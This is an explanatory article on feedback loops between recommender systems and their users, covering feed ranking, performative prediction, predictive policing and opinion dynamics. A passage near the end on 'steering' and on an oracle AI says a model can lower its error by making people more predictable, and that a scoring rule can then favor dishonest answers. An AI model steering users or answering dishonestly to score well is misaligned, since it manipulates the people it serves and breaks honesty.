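# Feedback Loops Between AI Systems and the People Who Use Them: Models, Evidence and Monitoring

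## How a recommender and its users form a loop

A recommender system is software that chooses or orders what each user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react. Social networks, video sites, music services and online shops all use such systems. The predictions are based on records of what people clicked, watched, shared or scrolled past. But people can only click on what the software shows them, and what they see may change what they want next time. Today's recommendations therefore affect the data used to make tomorrow's. This is a feedback loop, meaning that a system's output changes the people or data that later become its input. A chatbot is in a similar loop if its developer trains it on the ratings and conversations of people it has already influenced.

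Researchers have linked such loops to several harms. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) lists polarized opinions, poor service for groups that the data under-represent, and a rich-get-richer effect that makes it hard for new creators to find an audience. Other loops correct mistakes. A loop's effect depends on which of its parts respond to which, and how strongly.

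### How a feed gets made

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes what happens when a user opens Facebook. The system gathers posts shared by the user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out any that Meta has flagged as breaking its rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500. Other models then predict how the user would react to each remaining post. The system turns these predictions into a relevance score and ranks the posts by it, with some adjustment for variety so that several videos don't appear in a row.

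X, formerly Twitter, works in much the same way and has published more of the detail. It released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In the accompanying description, X (2026) lists 15 actions whose probability a model estimates for every candidate post, from liking and replying to blocking the author. The score is a weighted sum:

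score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Likes and reposts have positive weights, and blocks and reports have negative ones. X's description doesn't give the values, but invented ones show how much the ranking depends on them. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A provocative post with a 4% chance of each and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.04 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.34, so it ranks higher. If a reply counted only 1, the pleasant post would rank higher.

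The user then reacts, and the platform logs the reaction. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) calls this behavioral record the fuel of the engine. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of the 20-second videos, leaves the company with records on more than half a million videos. Meta's current list of signals consists largely of such records. It includes how often a person watched a video for more than 30 seconds in the past 14 days, and how many posts of the same type they have seen in the past hour, which is a direct result of earlier rankings.

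A user's reactions affect later recommendations in several ways. They become part of the user's own history, which changes the next prediction even if the model stays the same. They can also change the model itself. X says in its documentation for *Phoenix*, its ranking model, that it trains the production version continuously on real-time data. Reactions also affect what other people see. Meta's *Explaining ranking* gives the example of an Instagram post that will appear higher in someone's feed because many other users have interacted with it positively.

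### States, inputs and outputs

Control engineers, who design things like autopilots, already have terms for describing such a loop. A dynamical system is anything whose condition changes over time according to a rule. Its state is what it carries from one step to the next. A recommender's state is the numbers inside its model, and a user's state might be an opinion or an appetite for videos. Inputs come from outside the system, and outputs are what an observer can record. The rule, called the update rule, gives the next state from the current state and the input.

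Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, use this language to describe an AI system and its users together. For each of them they write two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here x is the state, u the input, y the output, t the time step, and w outside disturbances such as noise. The function f updates the state, and g determines the output. Each user has an f and a g, as does the AI system. The systems are coupled because the AI system's output is each user's input, and all the users' outputs together form the AI system's next input. The model can also include creators as further systems, with states such as a decision about what to make next.

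The loop is closed when both of those connections are in place. If either is missing, the loop is open, and the output never returns as input. Dean and colleagues add a stricter condition for the models they study: the AI system's output must change the user's state. A recommender that only refines its estimate of somebody's fixed tastes is still in a loop with that person, but it fails this condition because only the recommender changes. Many standard designs implicitly rely on tastes being fixed, since they represent a viewer's preferences as something to discover and leave out any effect of the recommendations on them.

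### A bored viewer, in numbers

To build intuition, Dean and colleagues take a single viewer whose attention span fades and who needs good videos to restore it. The viewer's state is attention, the input is the quality of the recommended video, and the output is watch time:

next attention = 0.5 × attention + video quality

watch time = video quality × attention

If quality stays at 1 and attention starts at 4, the next value of attention is 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3, followed by 2.5 and 2.25. Attention approaches 2, and its distance from 2 halves at every step. At 2, the rule produces the same value again (0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2). This is a stable point, meaning that the system returns to it after a small disturbance.

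This toy model shows how a short test on a feed can underestimate the effect of a change. Suppose the platform doubles quality to 2 once the viewer's attention has settled. Watch time immediately rises from 2 to 4. The better videos then gradually raise attention from 2 towards 4, which brings watch time to 8. A test that stopped after one step would measure only a third of the gain. The platform also can't log attention, only watch time, so it can't tell whether two minutes of viewing came from an attentive person watching a poor video or a tired person watching a better one.

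So far the recommender has ignored the viewer, so the loop is open. One simple way to close it is to let quality respond to watch time:

next quality = 1 + r × (watch time − 2)

If r is positive, the platform shows its better videos to people who watch a lot, and if r is negative, it shows them to people who are watching less. Suppose watch time rises above 2 by a small amount d. One step later, attention is 0.5 × d above its resting level and quality is r × d above its own. Since attention is near 2 and quality is near 1, these increases raise the new watch time by about (0.5 + 2r) × d. The factor 0.5 + 2r is the loop gain, the number by which a small change is multiplied after one trip round the loop.

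| Response r | Loop gain | Extra watch time, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (open loop) | 0.5, the viewer's memory alone | 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.07, 0.049 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.1, 0.11, 0.121 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| −0.9 | −1.3 | 0.1, −0.13, 0.169 |

A change dies away if the gain is smaller than 1 in size and grows if it is larger. The rows with positive r are reinforcing loops, which enlarge a change, and those with negative r are balancing loops, which counteract it. Either kind can settle or grow. The weak reinforcing loop still comes to rest, only more slowly, while the balancing loop with a gain larger than 1 in size overshoots further each time. Growth also has limits in practice, because nobody can watch for more than 24 hours a day. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about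 reinforcing loops in general, and warns that people often say "negative feedback loop" when they mean a harmful one. In engineering, the term means a balancing loop, which is usually welcome.

Some loops have several stable points, and where they settle depends on where they start. De Pasquale and colleagues describe an example where opinions run from 0 to 1 and the recommender shows everyone above 0.5 the most favorable content and everyone else the least favorable. Two people who begin at 0.51 and 0.49 finish at opposite ends. This is path dependence, in which the outcome depends on early events, and those events can be pure chance. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute includes two simulations of a post spreading through the same network with the same resharing probabilities, and the post reaches far more people in one than in the other.

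### Five places where a decision can come back

The claim that a system influences its users is too vague to test. Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions, many of them about fairness, and sorted the feedback loops into five types according to which part of the process the decision changes.

In a sampling feedback loop, a system's decisions change who uses it. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers drives some of them away, and the developer then collects even less of their speech. In a simulated platform with 1,000 users, people could leave when they got no recommendation, and newcomers joined each of two groups in proportion to its current size. The less interested group shrank from 504 members to 89. De Pasquale and colleagues tested the same idea in 2026 with groups whose chances of getting a recommendation differed by only ten percentage points,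 and one group again came to dominate.

In an individual feedback loop, the system's decision changes the person. The standard example is news recommendations that shift a reader's political opinion, and modelling how opinions change is a research area of its own.

A feature feedback loop changes the measurements that the software uses to describe a person, without changing the person. For example, a borrower who receives a loan and repays it gets a higher credit score, whether or not they have become more reliable. Similarly, the time a user spends on a type of video depends on how much of it the feed offered.

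A model's decisions can also change its training data, which has been called a machine learning (ML) model feedback loop. An employer's hiring software, for example, collects evidence only about the people it selected. Retraining isn't enough to create this loop. If the employer could learn how every applicant would have performed, the model's decisions wouldn't affect its data, however often it was retrained.

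Lastly, a decision based on a prediction can change the outcome being predicted. A lender that judges a customer risky may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. This becomes a loop when the lender trains its next model on data that includes that default.

The categories overlap in any real system, and one loop can make another hard to detect. If a user clicks on more football videos this month, the click log would look the same whether the user has developed a new taste for football or the feed just contains more of it. People may also react on purpose. For example, students who prepare for a published admissions test may become better qualified or only get better at the test. Pagan and colleagues call these reactions adversarial and acknowledge that the two cases are often hard to tell apart.

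Sorting loops this way also shows how one of them can reduce bias. In another of the group's simulations, two sets of users were equally interested in an item, but the software initially underestimated one set's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. New clicks corrected the measurements, and after 50,000 steps the underestimate had almost vanished. This result assumes that clicks reveal true interest. In a separate run, recommending an item raised the chance of a click by 20%, and not recommending it lowered the chance by as much. The model started out unbiased but learned from the inflated and deflated clicks until its estimates of users' interest were off by about 0.2 in both directions.

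### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

People often use "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" interchangeably to describe what feedback loops do to users. De Pasquale and colleagues define an echo chamber as an environment in which a person meets only opinions that match their own. "Filter bubble" is a narrower term that applies only when personalized selection has removed other material from view. Someone who follows 50 like-minded friends in a feed sorted strictly by date is in an echo chamber that no ranking software created. If a person has friends across the political spectrum but their personalized feed shows posts from only one side, they are in a filter bubble.

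The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Changing the ranking can help a person in a filter bubble, but it may do little for a person whose friends all agree. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that conversation among peers can keep pushing groups apart after the feed becomes more varied.

Both terms describe what one person sees, but a loop can have quite different effects across all users. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated shoppers and music listeners whose recommender retrained periodically on their choices. As people relied on it more, individuals could end up with a wider range of items, while total demand often became concentrated on the most popular ones.

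## Models retrained on data they helped to produce

When people's behavior changes, developers usually retrain. They collect recent data, fit a new model to it and replace the old model with it. But the old model may have helped cause the change.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never make economic forecasting possible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he reasoned that if a forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it and their actions change the outcome. Prices can respond to a forecast in this way, unlike the weather.

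In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing separately about election polls, accepted that publishing a forecast can change the outcome, but asked whether some forecast would still come true. Let p be the published forecast and R the response function, which gives the outcome that follows from each forecast. The forecast is correct if p = R(p).

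Suppose some of a candidate's supporters stay home when victory looks certain, so that the candidate's vote share is 70% minus 0.4 times the forecast share. A forecast of 60% then produces a result of 46%, while a forecast of 50% produces a result of 50%.

Such a forecast always exists if the outcome has an upper and a lower limit and R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, R is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right. The line starts on or above the diagonal where outcome and forecast are equal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

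To find that point, the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023). If voters in the example took the poll half as seriously, so that 0.4 became 0.2, the correct forecast would be about 58%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. In contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses ideas from machine learning to prove that accurate prediction of social events is always possible, and computationally efficient, however the predictions influence the data.

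### Retraining as a loop

A recommender makes a separate prediction for each person, and each prediction can affect that person's behavior.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a mathematical framework for models retrained on data they helped to produce in *Performative Prediction* (2021, first released in 2020). The name comes from the philosophy of language. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a person who says "I apologize" apologizes by saying it.

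In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses the model's parameters, written θ, to minimize its average loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The data come from a source that the model doesn't affect. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed source with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that people produce when model θ is in use. Retraining then follows a simple rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

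A model is performatively stable if retraining it on data it helped to produce gives back the same model. This requirement is weaker than the one for the stable points in the previous section, because it does not guarantee that the loop will return to that model after a disturbance.

Their simplest example is a biased coin, which can stand for a viewer who either watches a video or doesn't. Half of the viewers have watched similar videos before (X = 1) and half haven't (X = −1). The model predicts each viewer's chance of watching, and the prediction affects the real chance:

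prediction = 0.5 + θX

real chance = 0.5 + (μ + sθ)X

Here μ is the difference between viewers that would exist without the model's influence, and s is how strongly the data respond to the model. If μ = 0.1 and s = 0.25, a platform with θ = 0 treats everyone alike, and 60% of the first group and 40% of the second watch the video. Retraining on those figures gives θ = 0.1. With this model, the platform shows the video more to the first group and less to the second, so the figures become 62.5% and 37.5%. The next model has θ = 0.125, and the one after that has θ = 0.13125.

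Retraining settles at μ/(1 − s) = 0.133, where the model predicts 63.3% and 36.7% and viewers behave as predicted. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by s = 0.25, so s is the loop gain.

A negative s describes a balancing loop, in which predictions partly defeat themselves. For example, a navigation app that names the fastest route can send so many drivers there that it becomes slow. With s = −0.25, successive models are 0.1, 0.075 and 0.08125, and they eventually settle at 0.08, overshooting by less each time.

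The distribution map does not depend on which models the platform used before, so the same model always produces the same data. The bored viewer in the previous section, whose attention took several steps to recover, would fit this framework only if the platform waited for attention to settle before retraining.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining always settles, whatever the starting model. It depends on three quantities:

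- Sensitivity, s, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If two models differ by d, their data differ by at most s × d. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which someone would have to shift the points in one set of data to turn it into the other.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
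- Curvature, γ, is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. Mathematicians call a loss with γ above 0 strongly convex.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if sβ/γ is below 1. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is s.

The proof compares two deployed models a distance d apart. By the definition of sensitivity, their data differ by at most sd. Smoothness then means that the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βsd at any given point. At the point where the second loss is lowest, its slope is zero, so the slope of the first loss is at most βsd. Because the first loss has curvature γ, its own lowest point is within βsd/γ of that point. The two lowest points are the retrained models, which are therefore at most (sβ/γ) × d apart.

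If the ratio is below 1, retraining has brought the models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem implies that repeating such a step always leads to the same point, whatever the starting model. A lower ratio gets there faster. Removing 99% of the initial distance takes four rounds at a ratio of 0.25 and 44 rounds at 0.9.

None of the conditions is there just for convenience. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of failure for each.

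| Missing condition | Example | What retraining does |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | The loss is a straight line, βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and outcome y = sθ | Jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is, unless it starts at 0 |
| Smoothness | The loss has a sharp corner | Can jump between 2 and −1/(2s) forever |
| Ratio below 1 | Squared error, with outcome 1 + sθ and s = 1 | Goes 0, 1, 2, 3 and never stops |
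| Continuous response | Squared error, with outcome 1 if θ is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise | Goes 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and no stable model exists |

If s is 2 in the third example, retraining leaves only the model at θ = −1 unchanged. That model is "stable" only in this sense, because a model that starts at −0.9 moves to −0.8, then −0.6, then −0.2, and continues away from −1.

The jump in the last row is realistic, because any institution that acts when a prediction crosses a cutoff can produce one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Among public school students in Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

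Retraining can settle even when the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains its credit model on data from 18,357 people, who adjust three of their ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look less risky. Full retraining settled within a few rounds when people adjusted only a little, but failed to settle when they adjusted a lot. The team also tested a gradual version that takes one small step towards a better model in each round. The theory sets a stricter limit on how much people can adjust for this version. Every level of adjustment they tested was above that limit, yet the gradual version still settled at the lower levels.

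### Stability when people respond strongly

For several years it was unclear whether a better method than plain retraining could find a stable model when the ratio is above 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in general, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game with many possible strategies. Computer scientists think it unlikely that any efficient method for that exists. The result holds even when the model is trained on squared error and the response to its predictions follows a straight line.

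Above 1, efficient methods still work only in a very narrow band just past the threshold, and the band shrinks as the required precision increases. A developer could try to get back below 1 by penalizing large parameters, which raises the curvature, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful stable models. In the coin example, a heavy penalty would push every prediction towards 50%, so the model would hardly distinguish between viewers.

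Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by no longer requiring a single model. In their November 2026 paper, the developer keeps all the models produced during training and picks one at random for each prediction. The paper proves that this mixture is stable to within its regret per round, with no assumption about how people respond. Regret is the total loss of the models as they were used, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Many standard training methods guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero.

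Their method works even on the example that went 0, 1, 0, 1. If the developer retrains on all the data so far instead of only the latest round, the best model is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the models go 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and cluster around 0.5. No single model is stable here, but the mixture of models gets closer and closer to being stable.

The result also covers several platforms that influence the same people, and cases where the data depend on every model used so far, so it drops the assumption that people have no memory. One method it covers is gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each new observation and is the basis of most modern training. X's continuous training on live data is broadly similar. But the guarantee for gradient descent assumes a convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, and the large neural networks behind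 modern feeds don't have convex losses.

### Learning and steering

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model might do even better on the data that model would produce. In the coin example, error after deployment is lowest at μ/(1 − 2s) = 0.2, well above the stable value of 0.133.

| | Stable model, θ = 0.133 | More extreme model, θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the first group | 63.3% | 70% |
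| Share of that group who then watch | 63.3% | 65% |
| Average squared error after deployment | 0.2322 | 0.2300 |
| Average squared error on data from the stable model | 0.2322 | 0.2367 |

The more extreme model is wrong by five percentage points about both groups, but its overall error is lower because it makes viewers more predictable. Most of the error in predicting a yes-or-no choice comes from the uncertainty of the choice itself, which is greatest when the chances are even. The extreme model moves one group from 63.3% to 65% and the other from 36.7% to 35%, and the resulting drop in uncertainty outweighs the model's inaccuracy.

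Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide any such change in error into a part due to learning, which means predicting better under current conditions, and a part due to steering, which means moving people into conditions where prediction is easier. When the platform switches from 0.133 to 0.2, the learning part raises the error by 0.0044 and the steering part lowers it by 0.0067, for a net reduction of 0.0022. How much a platform can steer depends on its power over its users, which researchers have proposed ways to measure.

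The last row of the table shows why data gathered under a stable model never make another model look better. An analyst who tested the extreme model on the platform's existing logs would conclude that it was worse. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason. A developer can easily check whether a model is stable by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, checking whether it is the best possible model requires knowing how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would create.

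Ordinary retraining also undoes this kind of steering. If the platform began at 0.2, the next models would be 0.15 and 0.1375, moving back toward 0.133. But if the platform tried several models on live users and kept whichever had the lowest error afterwards, it might choose the extreme model without anybody having decided to change what people watch.

The difference between the stable model and the best one depends on how strongly people respond. With s = 0.05, the stable value is 0.105 and the best is 0.111, so a developer would lose little by using the stable model. With s = 0.35, the values are 0.154 and 0.333. Perdomo and colleagues prove in general that the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most proportional to s/γ, as long as the loss doesn't change too abruptly with the data. If s is negative, the best model is less extreme than the stable one, because strong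 predictions then make people harder to predict.

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, have met the same problem with an "oracle", a hypothetical AI that only answers questions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* says that such a system gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable. A scoring rule designed to reward only accuracy can then favor dishonest answers. The commenter suggests that human overconfidence might have a similar explanation, if confidence makes people more likely to succeed.

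### Data only from where the system looked

The platform in the coin example could see how every viewer behaved, but many systems record only the results of their own choices. The employer in the previous section, for example, never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied this problem in software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. Officers discover crimes in the places they patrol, and those crimes enter the records that determine the next patrols, so the loop can run even if the amount of crime never changes.

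The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn. Ideally, each area would get patrols in proportion to its crime.

Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The share of red balls still settles, but at a random level. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The final share is purely path-dependent, and the software never converges to the correct estimate that the crime rates are equal.

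Now suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of seeing a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. The correct share of patrols for B is 11/21, or 52.4%. But with that share and slightly more crime seen per patrol, B supplies 54.8% of the new balls, so its share of patrols keeps rising and approaches 100% in the long run. Hardly any new records then come from A, so the data contain little evidence that anything is wrong.

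Reports from residents reduce the problem, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B 53.6% of patrols, which is close to correct. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. For two neighborhoods in Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, the formula assigns about 60% of patrols to the first, instead of the correct 56.7%.

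Historical records can make the starting point very uneven. The first of those neighborhoods had 609 past incidents on record, and another, picked at random, had 7. Their estimated drug use differed far less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. In simulations that used only crimes discovered by police, the urn model eventually sent every patrol to the neighborhood with 609 recorded incidents.

To correct this, Ensign and colleagues discard records of discovered crimes in proportion to each area's share of patrols. If A gets 90% of patrols, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. Over 1,000 days with a crime rate of 10% in both areas, patrols would find about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software would keep about nine from each, matching the areas' equal crime rates. Reported crimes don't need to be discarded, since they don't depend on patrols.

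The correction changes only the input data, so it can work with existing software. The researchers tested it in 300 simulated years of PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other cities were using at the time. Without the correction, the share of patrols varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level. With it, the share stayed around the correct value, though with a lot of noise.

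These results depend on the assumption that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their solution might fail if it does. The model also leaves out any effect of patrols on crime. If patrols deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues suggest they can, the software changes both the amount of crime and the records of it.

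A feed has a similar gap in its data. A platform that knows how likely each post was to appear can use a version of the same correction, counting a click ten times if the post had a 10% chance of appearing and twice if it had a 50% chance. But this works only if every post had some chance of appearing. If an area gets no patrols or a post gets no views, there are no records to reweight.

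## How recommendations change one user's opinions and tastes

Most of the retraining models in the previous section leave out memory, but people keep their opinions from one day to the next. Someone who has just seen 20 articles on one side of an issue may react differently to the 21st.

### A reader and a news feed

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models one reader who follows one issue on a news site. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) still uses it as a baseline for models of many connected users.

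The reader's opinion lies between −1 (fully against) and 1 (fully in favor). Every article has a position of either −1 or 1. Each time an article appears, the opinion changes:

next opinion = a × initial opinion + b × current opinion + c × article's position

The three weights add up to 1. Here a is the pull of the reader's initial beliefs, b is memory, and c is the influence of the new article. In one of the paper's examples, a = 0.15, b = 0.70 and c = 0.15, and the reader starts at 0.30, mildly in favor. A favorable article moves the opinion to 0.045 + 0.21 + 0.15 = 0.405. An unfavorable one moves it to 0.105.

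The reader also decides whether to click:

chance of a click = 0.5 + 0.5 × opinion × article's position

At an opinion of 0.30, the reader clicks on 65% of favorable articles and 35% of unfavorable ones. This is confirmation bias, a preference for information that agrees with what a person already thinks. In the model, seeing the headline is enough to change the reader's opinion, even without a click.

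The recommender has access only to the reader's clicks. It first shows one article from each side, in random order, then tracks the share of each side's articles that the reader has clicked on. With probability 1 − ε it shows an article from the side with the higher share, and with probability ε it shows one from the other side. With ε = 0.05, about one article in 20 comes from the side with the lower share. If the shares are equal, the recommender picks a side at random.

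### Two places to settle

Suppose the favorable side stays ahead. Then 95% of articles have position 1 and 5% have position −1, so the average position is 1 − 2ε = 0.9. The opinion stops moving, on average, when the update rule gives back the same value:

opinion = (a × initial opinion + c × (1 − 2ε)) / (a + c) = (0.045 + 0.135) / 0.30 = 0.60

If the unfavorable side stays ahead, the second term becomes negative and the opinion settles near −0.30. If the site picks articles at random, that term is zero and the opinion settles at 0.15.

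| Feed | Average opinion | Share of articles clicked |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05, mostly favorable | 0.60 | 77% |
| ε = 0.05, mostly unfavorable | −0.30 | 63.5% |
| ε = 0.25, mostly favorable | 0.40 | 60% |
| ε = 0.25, mostly unfavorable | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| Random | 0.15 | 50% |

In both outcomes, the reader's clicks support what the recommender is already doing. At an opinion of 0.60, the reader clicks on 80% of favorable articles and 20% of unfavorable ones, so the recommender keeps showing favorable ones. At −0.30, the reader clicks on 65% of unfavorable articles and 35% of favorable ones, so the recommender has equally good evidence for showing unfavorable ones. In the second case, a reader who was mildly in favor has become mildly opposed, and the click log contains no sign of a problem.

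Chance early on helps decide which side the reader ends up on. After the first two articles, there is about a 13% chance that the reader has clicked on the unfavorable one and ignored the favorable one, which puts the unfavorable side ahead. But in one simulation by Rossi and colleagues, the reader got mostly unfavorable articles at first and still ended up on the favorable side.

Chance matters less when a reader starts with a strong opinion. The recommender can keep favoring one side only if the reader's opinion also settles on that side, so both outcomes are possible only for initial opinions between −(c/a)(1 − 2ε) and (c/a)(1 − 2ε). In the example, that range is −0.9 to 0.9, which includes nearly everyone. If a were 0.20 and c were 0.10, the range would be −0.45 to 0.45, and a reader who started at 0.6 could only settle on the favorable side.

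The reader in this model gives every headline the same weight, whichever side it supports. A balanced feed would therefore have a balanced effect. Confirmation bias affects the reader's opinion only because the recommender learns from the reader's clicks.

### What randomness costs

Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 makes the feed less one-sided. On the favorable side, the opinion settles at 0.40 instead of 0.60. A random feed would produce an opinion of 0.15, so the distortion falls from 0.45 to 0.25. But the share of articles clicked also falls, from 77% to 60%, so the site loses 17 of the 27 percentage points it had gained from personalization.

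As the randomness ε increases, clicks fall faster than distortion for two reasons. More of the articles disagree with the reader, and the reader's opinion becomes milder, so even the agreeable articles get fewer clicks. Rossi and colleagues show that the curve relating extra clicks to distortion depends only on the reader, not on ε. Adjusting the randomness therefore only moves a site using this kind of recommender along that curve. A site that maximizes only clicks will choose a point with a lot of distortion.

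### Interests with no anchor

The weight a anchors the opinion. Without it (a = 0), the opinion in the example would settle at 0.9 or −0.9, regardless of where the reader started. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when interests have no such anchor and no upper or lower limit.

A user's interests are called weakly degenerate if, given enough time, they move arbitrarily far from where they began, even if they later come back, and strongly degenerate if they move away and never return. There is a separate theorem for each kind, and both concern an item that the platform keeps showing forever.

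Weak degeneracy mainly requires a threshold level of interest. The next showing always has some chance of raising interest that is above the threshold and some chance of lowering interest that is below it. A long enough run of steps in one direction will take the interest outside any fixed range. Such a run may be very unlikely, but its probability has a fixed minimum above zero, so it will eventually happen if the number of attempts is unlimited.

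This condition is easy to meet. For example, it holds for a person whose interest always falls halfway back to normal, apart from random disturbances that follow a bell curve. A huge disturbance is always possible, so the theorem applies, even though this person's interest would be close to normal nearly all the time.

Strong degeneracy requires more. No single step can exceed some maximum size, very high interest must keep rising on average by at least a fixed amount per showing, and very low interest must keep falling in the same way. A straight-line rule shows the difference:

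next interest = g × current interest + constant

Here g is the loop gain. If g is above 1, interest grows exponentially unless it starts exactly at the balance point. In Rossi's model the corresponding number is b = 0.70, which is below 1, so the opinion settles.

If interests do behave this way, the recommender can only change how quickly they become extreme. Suppose a person's interest in an item rises when they click it and falls when they ignore it. A recommender with a perfect estimate of the person's interests will show the items they like best. Those items get the most clicks, which raise the person's interest in them further. Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes interests extreme fastest, provided that the items with the fastest-growing interest have reached the top of the ranking.

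In one simulation, a user saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. The recommender that drove the user's interests to extremes fastest was steering, in the previous section's terms: it ignored current interests and ranked items by how much a click would change them. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests was next fastest, followed by two standard learning algorithms and then random recommendations.

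The effect of exploration in this simulation depended on its amount. Adding a little noise to the perfectly informed recommender's scores made the user's interests become extreme faster. Without noise, the recommender kept showing the five items that the user had liked most at the start. With a little noise, it occasionally found an item in which the user's interest grew faster, and kept showing it. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process by spreading the showings over more items. Rossi's model has only two positions, so there is nothing further to discover and randomness only makes the feed more mixed.

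Another remedy is to keep adding new items. A platform with a limited catalog must eventually show some item over and over, but if new items arrive at a steady rate, it can limit how often a person sees any one of them. This helps only if the recommender shows the new items. The perfectly informed recommender still drove interests to extremes at every growth rate that Jiang and colleagues tried.

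The simulation also contains a balancing loop that the paper doesn't discuss. Each item's response to a click was a random number between −0.01 and 0.01. For roughly half of the items this number was negative, so a click lowered interest, as boredom would. Interest in those items keeps returning towards neutral, so strong degeneracy doesn't apply to them. A recommender that looks for high interest will tend to drop these items and concentrate on the others.

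### Preference amplification

In that model, knowing that a user likes one football video doesn't help predict whether they will like another. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) rejects this assumption as unrealistic, since recommenders work by generalizing from one item to similar ones. The paper analyzes matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The method multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get a score. The higher the score, the higher the predicted chance that the user will like the item.

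The key assumption is that users' preferences are always slightly stronger than the system predicts. If the score is positive, the true chance of a like is a little above the prediction, and if the score is negative, it is a little below. For example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted chance of 62%, but for a user with a sensitivity of 0.2, the lowest value in the simulations, the true chance is 69%. The system learns from the extra likes and raises the score, but the true chance is then above the new prediction too.

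Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the system's description of a user, a vector of numbers, stays unchanged only if the user is completely indifferent to everything. This state is unstable, and from any other starting point the vector's magnitude grows at every step.

The proof doesn't show how fast this happens, which the paper leaves as an open question. The gap between the predicted chance and the user's true chance shrinks once opinions are firm. At a score of 2, the prediction is 88.1% and the true chance is 88.3%, so further growth would be very slow. The result also depends heavily on the model's assumption that a user's true preferences are always the system's estimate plus a little more, which leaves the user no independent tastes to return to.

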